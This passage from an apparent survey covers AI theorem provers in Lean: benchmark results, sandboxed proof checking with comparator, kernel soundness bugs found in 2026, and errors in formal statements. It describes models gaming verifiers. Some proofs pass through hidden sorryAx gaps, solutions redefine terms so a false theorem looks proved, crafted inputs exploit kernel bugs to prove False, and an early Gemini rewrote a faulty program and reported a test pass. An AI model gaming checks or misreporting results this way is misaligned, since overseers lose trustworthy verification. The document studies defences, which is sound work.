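A model's score also depends on the version of Lean. Vamshi and Yang cite a measurement by Gu and colleagues in which Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version and 80% with a newer one. Names and tactics in Mathlib change, so a proof written in the style a model learned may no longer compile. A developer should train and test with the same versions, and report those versions with the score.

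### The strongest systems of 2026

*PutnamBench* contains 672 Putnam problems in Lean. When it appeared in 2024, provers could solve only a few of them, but two years later the leading systems can solve them all.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover is also trained on the results of Lean's proof checks. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that its prover, after large-scale reinforcement learning, solved 359 problems without other components. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports a full score in August 2026, after corrections to 28 faulty formal statements.

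| System | Result on PutnamBench | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | 49 of 658 (7.4%) | Up to 1,024 attempts |
| AlphaProof, published November 2025 | 56.1% of a held-out part | 500 chip-days on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | 359 of 660 (54.4%) | 8 × 8 attempts |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the sets of problems and the budgets differ. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had reported 672 out of 672 by September 2026, so the benchmark can no longer be used to rank the best provers.

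Aleph called Lean 2,538 times per problem on average and 37,061 times for one problem, for a total of about 1.7 million checks. Logical Intelligence says it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of code, but doesn't say whether Lean's verdicts were the training reward. Aleph did depend heavily on those verdicts while it worked on the problems.

A general-purpose model can also do well with this kind of feedback. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a program that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with default settings. AxiomProver, a specialised system, had already solved the same 12. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that it finished eight by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. These scores don't show how much a prover gains from training on Lean's verdicts, because a model without special training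 for Lean can reach the same score by using the verdicts to correct its work.

The systems still differ on harder tests. *MerLean-Prover* solved 10 of 23 theorems on another benchmark, FormalQualBench. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult theorems, most with known informal proofs, and checks submissions with comparator, a tool designed to withstand malicious proofs. Seed-Prover led lean-eval at the start of June 2026 with 45 solved problems, and Axiom Prover led by early September with 264. The benchmark adds problems over time, so part of the increase may come from a larger set.

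### Proofs that compiled but were unfinished

Ren and colleagues reported that the smaller version of their model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. They called this "skill discovery" and noted that the small model often used certain library functions for the sizes of sets, such as Cardinal.toNat. In May 2025, Rute found this pattern suspicious because it could trigger a bug in Lean, and he asked DeepSeek to recheck all its proofs. According to Vamshi and Yang, DeepSeek's technical report links the pattern to that bug.

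In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang published an audit of how often such proofs got through an ordinary check. They ran three provers, including the small DeepSeek model, on four benchmarks. They compared plain sampling, in which the model writes many independent proofs, with a tree search that first proposes steps in English and then concentrates on the most promising ones. The Kimina server compiled each proof and checked for `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that passed.

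The other two provers had no successful proofs that depended on sorryAx. Nor did the DeepSeek model on three of the benchmarks. On PutnamBench, with 659 problems, its results were quite different:

| Method and attempts per problem | Passed compilation and the sorry check | Depended on sorryAx | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
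| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 let plain sampling solve one more problem, though the gain seemed to be five before the audit.

One of the rejected proofs, for a problem from 1997, looks like a normal proof by induction. Its difficult step tries several tactics, the last of which is `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem. That tactic can leave the goal unproved and close it with `sorryAx`, and under certain conditions Lean doesn't report this. The model never wrote the word `sorry`, so scanning the text for it would not have revealed the gap. The kernel was correct to accept the term, which was valid given the axiom. The problem's statement is true, but the model had not proved it.

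Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the higher counts under tree search to the search procedure, and their figures support this caution. At 128 attempts, 44% of the apparent successes from sampling depended on sorryAx, against 43% from search, so search produced more real proofs and more unfinished ones, in nearly the same ratio as sampling. At 32 attempts the shares were 31% and 41%, but the first is only 4 proofs out of 13, and each result comes from a single run. However, Vamshi and Yang suggest that search could increase the number of unfinished proofs from a model that already writes them. This is plausible because the search rewarded proofs that passed the unaudited check. Repeating the experiment with the axiom audit inside the search would help settle the question.

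The audit added one line to each file and compiled it again. Vamshi and Yang removed only proofs that depended on sorryAx. That was enough to find this fault, but a reward program should reject every axiom outside the standard three. *MerLean-Prover* does so, and also requires the file to build cleanly and the original theorem statement to be unchanged.

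## Protecting the proof check against misleading proofs

An axiom audit exposes unfinished proofs, but it runs in the same Lean process as the file it audits. The file's author can define new tactics, change Lean's notation and run arbitrary code while Lean builds the file. Most authors use these features to shorten their proofs, but the same features can also make a false or unproved theorem look proved.

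The Lean Language Reference describes four checks of increasing strength. It says the weakest is enough for everyday work and recommends the strongest, a tool called comparator, for proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

### Editor marks, axiom lists and replayed proofs

When the kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows a blue double check mark beside it. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Either result rules out a gap or a `sorry` in the theorem itself and protects against accidental bugs in tactics. But the proof may still rely on an earlier theorem that contains a `sorry`, or on a false axiom.

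Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean accepts. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company found that one of Lean's text functions gave different results in compiled code and under its logical definition. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that a piece of text was empty, while `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code, proved that it wasn't. Any theorem follows from such a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` listed the axiom that `native_decide` had added.

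Code that Lean has run can still make the axiom list misleading, because a program inside a Lean file can use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel has never checked.

A tool called lean4checker catches this by sending the stored definitions and proofs through the kernel again. It reads them from the .olean files that Lean writes when it builds a project. This also exposes errors in Lean's own bookkeeping, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. However, lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the .olean files, so an attacker could craft one that corrupts the check. The submitted code also runs during the build, and if it has compromised the machine, later checks on that machine can't be trusted.

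| Check | What it adds | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue marks or a clean build | Catches gaps in the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The axioms, the imported libraries and all the code in the files |
| List of axioms | Catches gaps in earlier theorems, and added axioms | The honesty of the code in the files and libraries |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | The stored files, the machine that built them, and the notation of the statement |
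| comparator with a second kernel | Catches altered statements and code that attacks the check | The user's own statement file, the sandbox, comparator itself, and at least one of the kernels |

All four also rely on the formal statement meaning what its author intended.

### How comparator works

To use comparator, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. For the sum of squares, the challenge would contain the definition of sumSq and the statement of six_mul_sumSq. The model submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package registry, describes what happens next:

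1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox that can write to little more than the project's build folder.
2. In another sandbox, it exports the result as a list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition on which the statement depends, are the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
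6. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, an independent kernel.

Lean loads .olean files directly into memory, where a crafted file could do damage, so comparator reads and validates exported text instead. The challenge doesn't really need a sandbox, since the user wrote it, but the extra precaution adds little overhead.

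Comparing definitions matters as much as replaying the proof. Suppose a challenge is to prove the false statement that sumSq n equals T(n). A solution could redefine sumSq as T and leave the text of the theorem unchanged. The theorem would then mean that T(n) equals itself, which has a valid proof with no unusual axioms. lean4checker would accept this proof, but Comparator would reject it because sumSq has a different definition in the challenge.

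The user must not have compiled the solution earlier on the same machine, because its code could have altered the challenge. Comparator must run without administrator rights, and the solution's code must not be able to escape the sandbox. Reservoir's recommended command works around a vulnerability in the current sandboxing program. Lean's kernel must be correct. If the user has switched on nanoda as a second kernel, at least one of the two must be correct.

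Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. If the task is to supply a function f and prove that f(n) equals sumSq n, the model can define f as sumSq and prove the theorem in one step. Comparator accepts this because every proof is valid and every type matches, even though the solution provides no new formula. In a similar example from Reservoir, a solver answers whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by repeating the hypothesis. Reservoir warns that a person or another program must always review such solutions.

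A checker can also work without a trusted file containing the user's own copy of the statement, but then it has nothing to compare the submitted theorem with. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* presents a checker of this kind that looks for known exploits. The checker can't guarantee complete soundness, and the page recommends a tool such as comparator for critical proofs.

In May 2025, during discussion of DeepSeek's invalid proofs, Rute called for a checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, and whose failures Lean's developers would treat as seriously as kernel bugs. Comparator largely fits that description. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built it for the AIMO competitions, in which language models submit Lean proofs.

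### OEIS Open and its three containers

The benchmark *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, August 2026) uses a similar check. It tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, using Lean translations from an earlier project. A model could solve a task by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

The models had command-line access and could have tried to tamper with Lean, its library or the statement. Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, therefore split each attempt across three isolated environments, called containers, with no network access.

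| Container | What happens there | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model works on its proof | Tampering with Lean or the statement has no effect, because only the proof's source text leaves the container |
| Compile | A clean copy of Lean builds the submitted proof | Code that runs during the build can't reach the program that gives the verdict |
| Scorer | A program called SafeVerify compares the compiled proof with the benchmark's own copy of the statement | The model can't substitute another statement, change a definition or add an axiom |

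SafeVerify adapts lean4checker and is older than comparator. It replays the submission through a fresh kernel and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Unlike comparator, it is vulnerable to a malicious submission that could corrupt the .olean file during the build, before the scorer loads it. Adamczewski lists the kernel, SafeVerify and container isolation as the parts one must still trust.

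With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. Adamczewski then rechecked all of Opus 4.8's submissions with comparator. Comparator did not confirm the accepted solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. This lowered Opus 4.8's total to 144.

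The change is small, but it includes errors in both directions that a single checker would not have revealed. Adamczewski plans to use comparator in future versions. The two tools agreed on 142 solved conjectures, which is good evidence that the checks surrounding Lean's kernel worked, but much weaker evidence about the kernel itself, because both tools rely on it.

### False proofs that kernels accepted in 2026

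The most serious kernel bugs are soundness bugs, which let someone prove False, a statement that has no proof in a consistent logic. Any other statement then follows from False.

In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura argued that independent kernels would limit the damage from such bugs. A false proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel should fail in another that doesn't share it.

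Bugs in Lean itself began to appear in July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator runs the kernel in a separate process, so the bug did not affect it.

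Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

The proof depended on two unrelated bugs. The postmortem quoted by skybrian explains that Lean's kernel dropped one part of certain type definitions during an internal construction and so never checked it. nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name. Kumar's proof used the part that Lean's kernel skipped to hold an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

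Another user had reported the gap in nanoda, and its developer had fixed it a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested another explanation, that recent models are strong enough to find such bugs. Both explanations could be true, and the later discoveries make Breitner's more plausible.

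On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. A program inside the file had to send the definition directly to the kernel. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even through comparator, because the faulty definition survived the export.

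The discovery led to a wider search for errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected users of comparator who relied on Lean's kernel alone.

In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) announced fixes for three more routes to False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for them. The defects were of different kinds:

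- **Order of questions.** The kernel stored earlier answers about whether two expressions were equal and combined them in a way that its own test did not justify. The answer to a question could therefore depend on which questions had come before it.
- **An undecided test.** When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" where it should have rejected the input. This switched off a later safeguard.
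- **Memory management.** A counter that tracks the use of an object in memory could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the resulting corruption to obtain a proof of False.

All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they don't cast doubt on ordinary Lean projects, but they matter for a program that accepts proofs from a model. The same release also can't be built with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because their bugs can make Lean unsound in rare cases. The trusted base of a proof check therefore includes software unrelated to logic, such as GMP.

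### How much protection a second kernel gives

The bugs of July and September are a fair test of de Moura's argument, and the results are mixed.

| Defect in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a type definition (July) | A week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug | Had the same defect |
| Order of questions (September) | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
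| Undecided test (September) | Accepted the bogus proof | Probably unaffected |
| Memory management (September) | Unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Runs on Lean's runtime |

lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". As one would expect, it shared the July defect. But it seems to have escaped the undecided test, where nanoda, although its developer works independently in another language, accepted the bogus proof. A different author and language make shared mistakes less likely, but they can't rule them out.

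Multiplying the error rates of two kernels would overstate the protection from using both, because Kumar's proof was not a random sample. It exploited a gap in each kernel at once. An attacker who knows one bug in each kernel may be able to combine them, even if the bugs are unrelated.

One assumption in The Lean Language Reference, that no implementation bug affects all the checkers simultaneously, is too weak as worded. In July, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof, although no single bug affected both. Comparator's page gives the right condition, that at least one kernel be correct, and the old nanoda did not meet it.

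A second kernel is still well worth using. It made Kumar's false proof harder to construct and stopped both exploits of the question-order bug. It also takes little processor time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean's proof checkers, estimates that nanoda needs 16 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, compared with 34 for the official kernel. Both kernels need to be kept up to date, because Kumar's proof passed only a nanoda version that was already obsolete. If the kernels disagree, a training program should withhold the reward and save the proof for a person to examine.

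Breitner reported in February 2026 that the Arena had five separate checkers. By late November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages that included COBOL and TeX. The Arena runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and rightly ranks entries first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none, but lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs.

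If a checker declines a test, for instance because it doesn't support some feature or runs out of time, the Arena counts that separately from errors. Like any list of tests, the Arena's invalid proofs cover only errors that someone has listed, and nobody had listed the July and September bugs.

A user also gets fewer independent checks than the number of entries suggests, because a kernel that is a modified copy of another may have inherited its bugs. Kiota's developers, for example, state on Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* that they wrote it from scratch, without copying nanoda. Kiota also recalculates some facts about types that other programs take from the exported file. A user choosing a second or third kernel should look for such independence before considering speed.

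### A smaller kernel or a verified one

Lawrence Paulson, one of the original developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, favours a smaller kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic), he discusses the Collatz case and admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

His position has a good technical basis. Lean's kernel contains rules for creating new types, such as lists or trees, and generates an induction principle for each. In Isabelle and related systems, a program outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler notions and proves their properties. If that program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. The defect behind the Collatz disproof was in Lean's rules for new types, so this design would have kept it outside the trusted base.

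Moving these rules out of Lean's kernel would require rebuilding much of the existing library. It would also make proofs longer, because every type would have to be constructed from simpler notions. Lean stores its proofs so that other programs can recheck them, and the Arena's exported copy of Mathlib already takes up 5.9 GB. The case for a smaller kernel is strong for someone designing a new proof assistant, but a developer who already depends on Mathlib can't easily act on it. A smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory bug either, because even a tiny kernel runs on a runtime system.

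A verified checker addresses that problem too. Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose developers have proved, down to the machine code, that it accepts only valid theorems. Kumar, one of its developers, published the Collatz disproof as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. He therefore had a commercial reason to draw attention to Lean's bugs, but Lean's developers confirmed this one. Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it can't simply replace Lean's kernel.

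*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the nearest equivalent for Lean, a checker that has been partly proved correct. The work had uncovered one soundness bug in 2024, but the verification was incomplete, and lean4lean still had the July defect two years later. Lean also checks these proofs itself, so a bug in its kernel could in principle let through a false proof that the checker is correct. This risk is remote, and the benefit of finding bugs during verification outweighs it. For now, checking proofs with several independent kernels is the most practical protection for Lean, but verification is the better long-term goal.

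Until then, people may have to catch incorrect proofs that the kernels accept. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a public wager on whether, within one year, an incorrect proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both AI systems and people. Kumar's disproof doesn't settle the wager, because everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

That case was unusually easy to catch. Kumar claimed to have solved a famous problem, so people had good reason to look closely, and his file contained code that an ordinary proof wouldn't need. A false proof of an obscure but plausible conjecture would attract less suspicion, and most of the conjectures in OEIS Open have probably received little attention. Length also makes review harder. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which no person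 will read in full. Reviewers can still search a long file for code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, and a reward program can reject any file that contains it. That rule would have stopped the Collatz disproof before either kernel checked it, but it would also reject some legitimate proofs that define their own tactics.

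## Making sure the formal statement says what was meant

Comparator checks a model's theorem against the user's own copy of the statement, so it can't detect a mistake in that copy. The kernel can't either, because it never receives the original question. A person has to judge whether the formal statement captures the task.

### Three small mistakes

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list meets it. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program that returns only zeros meets it. If the output must also contain the same distinct numbers as the input, a program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification has to require that each number occur in the output exactly as often as in the input.

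Contradictory hypotheses are a more serious fault, because any conclusion follows from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, gives an example from FormalMath, a large set of exercises in Lean. The problem describes a sequence in which, for every positive n, the sum of the terms a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive, so the hypothesis must also hold at n = 0. Lean's library treats 0 as having no divisors, so the hypothesis there becomes 0 = 2⁰ = 1. No sequence satisfies this, so a model can prove the theorem in a line or two without any number theory.

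The third mistake comes from Lean's convention that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a task writer copies the method of the algebraic graders and asks for a proof that the sum minus the candidate is zero for every n. T(n) is never smaller than S(n), so Lean's difference is always 0. At n = 4, for example, 30 − 54 = 0. The statement for T is therefore true, and every kernel will correctly accept a proof of it. Stating that the sum and the candidate are equal, or subtracting them as integers, removes the problem.

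The same convention can turn a true claim into a false one. Another FormalMath problem is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, with a and b positive. This is true, since b² − 4b + 5 = (b−2)² + 1. But in Lean's natural numbers b² − 4b is 0 for b up to 4, so the second formula gives 5 four times and then 10, 17 and so on. It never gives 2, which is 1² + 1, so no model can prove the Lean version.

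### How models translate problems, and how to test the result

Language models now translate many informal statements into formal ones, a task known as autoformalisation. The model drafts a Lean statement, Lean reports syntax and type errors, and the model revises its draft until it compiles. None of the mistakes above would stop a file from compiling.

Systems that formalise whole papers also have to prove what they have stated, and may revise a statement when the proof fails. Such a revision is sometimes legitimate, because papers leave assumptions implicit. But a model can also add an assumption that the paper never makes. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, counts such an addition as an error even if the proof then succeeds.

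*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists back-translation as one test of faithfulness. A second model, which hasn't seen the original text, translates the Lean statement into English, and a person compares the translation with the original. This can expose omissions, such as a missing reference to the input in a sorting specification. It is less likely to expose the subtraction error, because "the difference is zero" is the natural English translation of that statement.

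A prover can also try to prove the statement's negation. If it succeeds, the statement is false, and either the translation or the source is wrong. To check for contradictory hypotheses, the prover can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Neither check detects a statement that is true but weaker than intended.

Testing a formal statement against known examples can show whether it says what was meant, provided that some of the examples are wrong. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list. Correct examples alone won't expose a weak specification, because it accepts all of them. For a definition such as sumSq, Lean can calculate sumSq 4 and confirm that it is 30.

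Finally, two people or models can formalise the task independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This works well for specifications, where the equivalence must hold for every input and output. It works less well for theorems, because any two true statements imply each other. A sufficiently strong prover could prove the sum-of-squares formula equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem by proving both. For theorems, the test is therefore informative only if the prover is limited to simple steps that turn one statement into the other. Even then, both versions may share a mistake, such as using natural numbers where the task needs integers.

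### How often statements are wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark for provers, and finds that most of the benchmark's problems were simpler than the originals. For *Paper2Lean*, four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 Lean statements written by its own system with the 20 papers they came from, and judged 473 of them (95.7%) faithful. The two studies cover different mathematics and apply different standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. The 21 statements not judged faithful, about one per paper, were all in projects that Lean had accepted without a `sorry`.

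Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for errors automatically. Their programs look for risky patterns, such as a division, and try to prove the condition that would make the pattern safe, such as a non-zero denominator. If they can't, they report a finding. They ran on 13 versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. These were the main kinds:

| Kind of finding | Number |
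|---|---|
| Possible division by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Square roots, logarithms and similar functions outside their usual range | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that may drop a remainder | 538 |
| An axiom or `sorry` that a proof could exploit | 199 |
| A counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Most findings are only warnings. A language model reviewed those for one benchmark, ProverBench, and dismissed 35%. The serious findings are the 398 (8%) that a program could certify, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these were axioms in ProverBench.

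Neither total is an error rate. The count includes seven versions of miniF2F, so one faulty statement can appear several times, and the programs can't detect when a statement omits part of the question. They certified at most 13 faults among the 488 problems in any version of miniF2F, or under 3%, whereas *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found errors in about 40%. The versions differ somewhat, but finding most translation mistakes clearly requires a reader who understands the problem.

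Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, proved a weaker version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared, so a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

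Specialists can misjudge a statement too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a Lean statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's condition that the space be finite-dimensional. They call this condition essential, but the result holds without it because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. This follows from the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise, and proving it also solves the exercise.

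Language models can help find suspicious statements, but they aren't reliable judges. On a set of 92 problems chosen for their known errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the definitions each statement depends on. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly. Answering "unfaithful" every time would have scored 56%, because they had deliberately looked for the projects' past mistakes. The 82.7% is uncertain because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the initial reference labels, and a person reviewed only its low-confidence cases.

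### When a model writes both the specification and the code

A model that writes both the specification and the code can make them agree by weakening the specification or by changing the program. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an example with tests. An early version of Google's Gemini, given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test of it, rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. Something similar can happen with proofs. The model of Ma and colleagues wrote small programs that passed verification, alongside patches that failed the real project's tests.

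lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, is a larger case. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte, and states that compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. On its own, this is a weak specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, although they compress nothing. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made in some other way. The library has further proofs about the compression format and its checksums, which rule out such a trivial solution.

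*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude attacked a copy of lean-zip with the theorems and documentation removed. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to make it fail. About 105 million runs over 19 hours produced four inputs that crashed the program, but the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

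The crashes had two causes. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the proofs did not cover because nobody had written a specification for it. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and this code requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

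The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program write far more than that. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. A proof about lean-zip assumes that the runtime is correct, so proving more theorems about the compression code would not have exposed the bug.

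The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors and found none in the proved code, but this is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the theorems. Lean's type system already prevents most of the memory errors that have occurred in zlib. The main theorem rules out bugs that silently change the data, and the fuzzers could have missed such a bug because it might not have caused a crash.

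### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and include claimed solutions to many famous questions. Readers have to look at each result separately to find out what Lean has confirmed.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI-generated mathematics papers have been formalised. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or repairable, and worries mainly about the part without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three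 manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, in some cases to correct claims or clarify hypotheses. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the sign error, but it can't detect that a hypothesis is missing from the manuscript.

A Lean proof may cover only part of the claim. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 prominent families and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result. In five others, Lean covered only a companion result. For the Mahler conjecture, about the volumes of convex bodies, Xie lists a Lean proof for symmetric bodies only, although the manuscripts also claim the general case. For a result on computation in fluid flows, Lean covers some lemmas but not the main theorem. These labels are provisional because Xie relied on AI readings of the files and compiled none of them.

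OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of the formal proofs as "unchecked", so a reader must also compare the formal statements with those in the manuscripts. Qiu and colleagues found one manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), while the Lean statement omits "two-dimensional". The accompanying documentation mentions the omission. Dropping such a condition strengthens a theorem about all complexes of some kind, as in the linear algebra exercise, but weakens a theorem claiming that a certain complex exists, because a complex of higher dimension would also satisfy the statement.

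Lean cannot check whether a result is new, even when the formal statement is faithful and the proof is valid. Xie notes that a mathematician had posted one of the results, about operator algebras, two weeks before OpenAI's release. The manuscript acknowledges the earlier posting.

### Misplaced confidence and the work of reviewing a statement

Critics worry that people stop looking for problems once they hear the word "proved". *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour, which may be almost useless if it assumes that the program always finishes. The prover will still report success. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the physical world. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability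 Is Σ₁*, add that a proof that software has no exploit moves some of the risk elsewhere, as with lean-zip's runtime, rather than removing all of it.

Defenders reply that a person has much less to check. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes leaving the answer to the verifier and the question to the human. An earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, listed twelve main results with the exact Lean theorem for each. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, this gives a reader twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages of argument. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the matching assumption in the paper. One paper's Lean version has about 26,000 lines, but its author can confirm the statements without reading the proofs.

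Reviewing only the formal statements saves work, but less than a count of theorems suggests, because a statement depends on definitions elsewhere in the project. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 items. A selection program picked 14 of them for a person to review, which is still far less to read than the whole proof.

But those few definitions can be difficult to read. One theorem in Qiu and colleagues' collection concerns a series of random steps, each with an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. A definition in the Lean version treated each step as already known beforehand. The expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem covered only a process that never moves. Changing an index from k to k + 1 fixed the error.

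For mathematics, the defenders have the better argument. Many statements are short and rest largely on library definitions that other people have used and tested, and a specialist can read them in an afternoon. Software is harder because a specification that covers the compiler, the processor and the physical machine under control may be so long that reviewing it is as difficult as reviewing the program. In that case, a proof is still worth having for the critical parts, but the system also needs ordinary testing, which revealed both of lean-zip's faults.

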